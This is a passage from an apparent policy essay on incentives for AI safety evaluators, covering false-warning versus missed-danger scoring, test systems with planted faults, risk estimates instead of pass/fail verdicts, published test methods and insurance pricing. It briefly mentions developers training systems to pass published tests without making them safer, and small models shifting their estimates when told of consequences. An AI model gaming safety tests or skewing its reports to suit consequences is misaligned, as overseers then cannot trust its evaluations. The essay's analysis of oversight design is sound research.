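Another remedy is to penalise false warnings as well as missed dangers. Researchers already do this with automated content moderators that flag harmful text. *Safety-Flag* (2026) scores them by combining the two error rates, weighted by how common harmful content is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Which of the tested moderators scores best depends on those weights. One model scores best when no more than 5% of content is harmful, while another does so only when harmful content is common and misses are weighted heavily.

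Someone must therefore decide, before scoring begins, how much worse a missed danger is than a false warning. A regulator that decides it is 100 times as bad should expect many false warnings and accept them.

The larger difficulty is finding out which verdicts were wrong. In the example of the 100 systems, evaluators catch 84% of dangerous systems on average if they improve their research until the centres of the curves are 3 apart and keep the cut-off at 2. They catch the same share if they only lower the cut-off to 1, but they then give about 15 false warnings instead of about 2. An overseer would therefore have to count false warnings to tell whether evaluators had become better informed or only more cautious. But when developers change or withdraw a system after a warning, they hide whether the warning was false.

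With only two dangerous systems, luck matters too. An evaluator that catches half of all dangerous systems has a one-in-four chance of catching both.

An overseer could partly solve this by giving evaluators a mix of safe test systems and dangerous ones whose faults it knows. It would need about 30 dangerous systems to reliably distinguish an evaluator that catches half of them from one that catches 84%. This may be practical if researchers can make the dangerous ones by modifying existing models. But evaluators might learn to find planted faults without getting better at finding faults that nobody has thought of.

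### Reporting the risk instead of passing or failing

A warning alone doesn't show how likely a system is to be dangerous. In the example with the cut-off at 1, a system that scores 1 has about a 2% chance of being dangerous and one that scores 3 has about a 53% chance, but both get the same warning. If evaluators reported these percentages, developers and governments could respond more strongly to the second system and would have less reason to ignore warnings altogether.

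Separating the estimate from the decision could also protect the evaluator's incentive to learn. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) study software trained to classify cases where one error is much worse than the other, such as missing pneumonia on a scan. Engineers often train such software with a heavier penalty for the worse error. This leads the software to make the right choice given what it has learned, but it can also reduce the incentive to learn. In the paper's two applications, training with equal penalties and adjusting the predictions afterwards worked better.

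Training software differs from paying a firm, and a higher penalty can, up to a point, make research more worthwhile for raters. Still, the result suggests it would be sensible for the evaluator to estimate the risk and be judged on the quality of that estimate, and for a regulator or the developer's board to decide how much risk to accept.

Credit ratings show why this may not be enough. Raters have some twenty grades, yet regulators and investors still turned BBB- into a pass mark. An evaluator that knows a developer will have to stop above a 5% risk isn't really giving a neutral estimate when it chooses between 4% and 6%. The small models whose estimates changed when they were told about the consequences suggest that this could happen without any intention to mislead. The assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues avoid part of the problem because they grade how thorough an audit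 was, but that also means they don't measure how dangerous the system is.

If evaluators published their testing methods, estimates skewed toward caution would be easier to challenge. A developer could check whether the evaluator had followed its own rules, and other evaluators could repeat the tests that didn't require confidential access. Publishing the methods would also help courts recognise careful work.

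Langenbucher acknowledges that publication has drawbacks. Competitors could copy methods that an evaluator had paid to develop, and the industry might settle on poor methods too early. Developers might also train their systems to do well on the published tests without making them safer. Evaluators could reduce that risk by publishing the general method and keeping the test questions secret, but outsiders would then be less able to check the result.

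### Making insurers pay for their estimates

An insurer expresses its estimate of risk as a price, so the estimate is on a scale and the insurer has money at stake. Weil expects competition to penalise insurers for estimating risk either too high or too low. An evaluator hired by an insurer would have a client that wanted an accurate estimate rather than a favourable one. Weil's example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate how well cars prevent crashes with pedestrians.

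Competition will restrain over-caution only if developers can choose between several insurers. Few insurers may want to cover very large AI accidents, and those that do may all charge extra when they are unsure. Suppose they can't tell whether the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident is 0.1% or 1%, so they charge for 1%, which is $10 million a year. If the true chance is 0.1%, the developer overpays by $9 million a year.

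Weil welcomes such surcharges because they reward openness, which is reasonable when a developer is hiding information. But when nobody knows how to measure a risk, the surcharge works much like a false warning. It may do less damage than a failed audit, since a developer that can afford it can continue.

Weil's proposal to hold insurers liable for false risk assessments could expose them to the one-sided threat that credit raters faced. People hurt in an accident would sue over an estimate that was too low, while a developer given an estimate that was too high would probably look for another insurer. For a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for, the danger is instead that insurers will warn too little.
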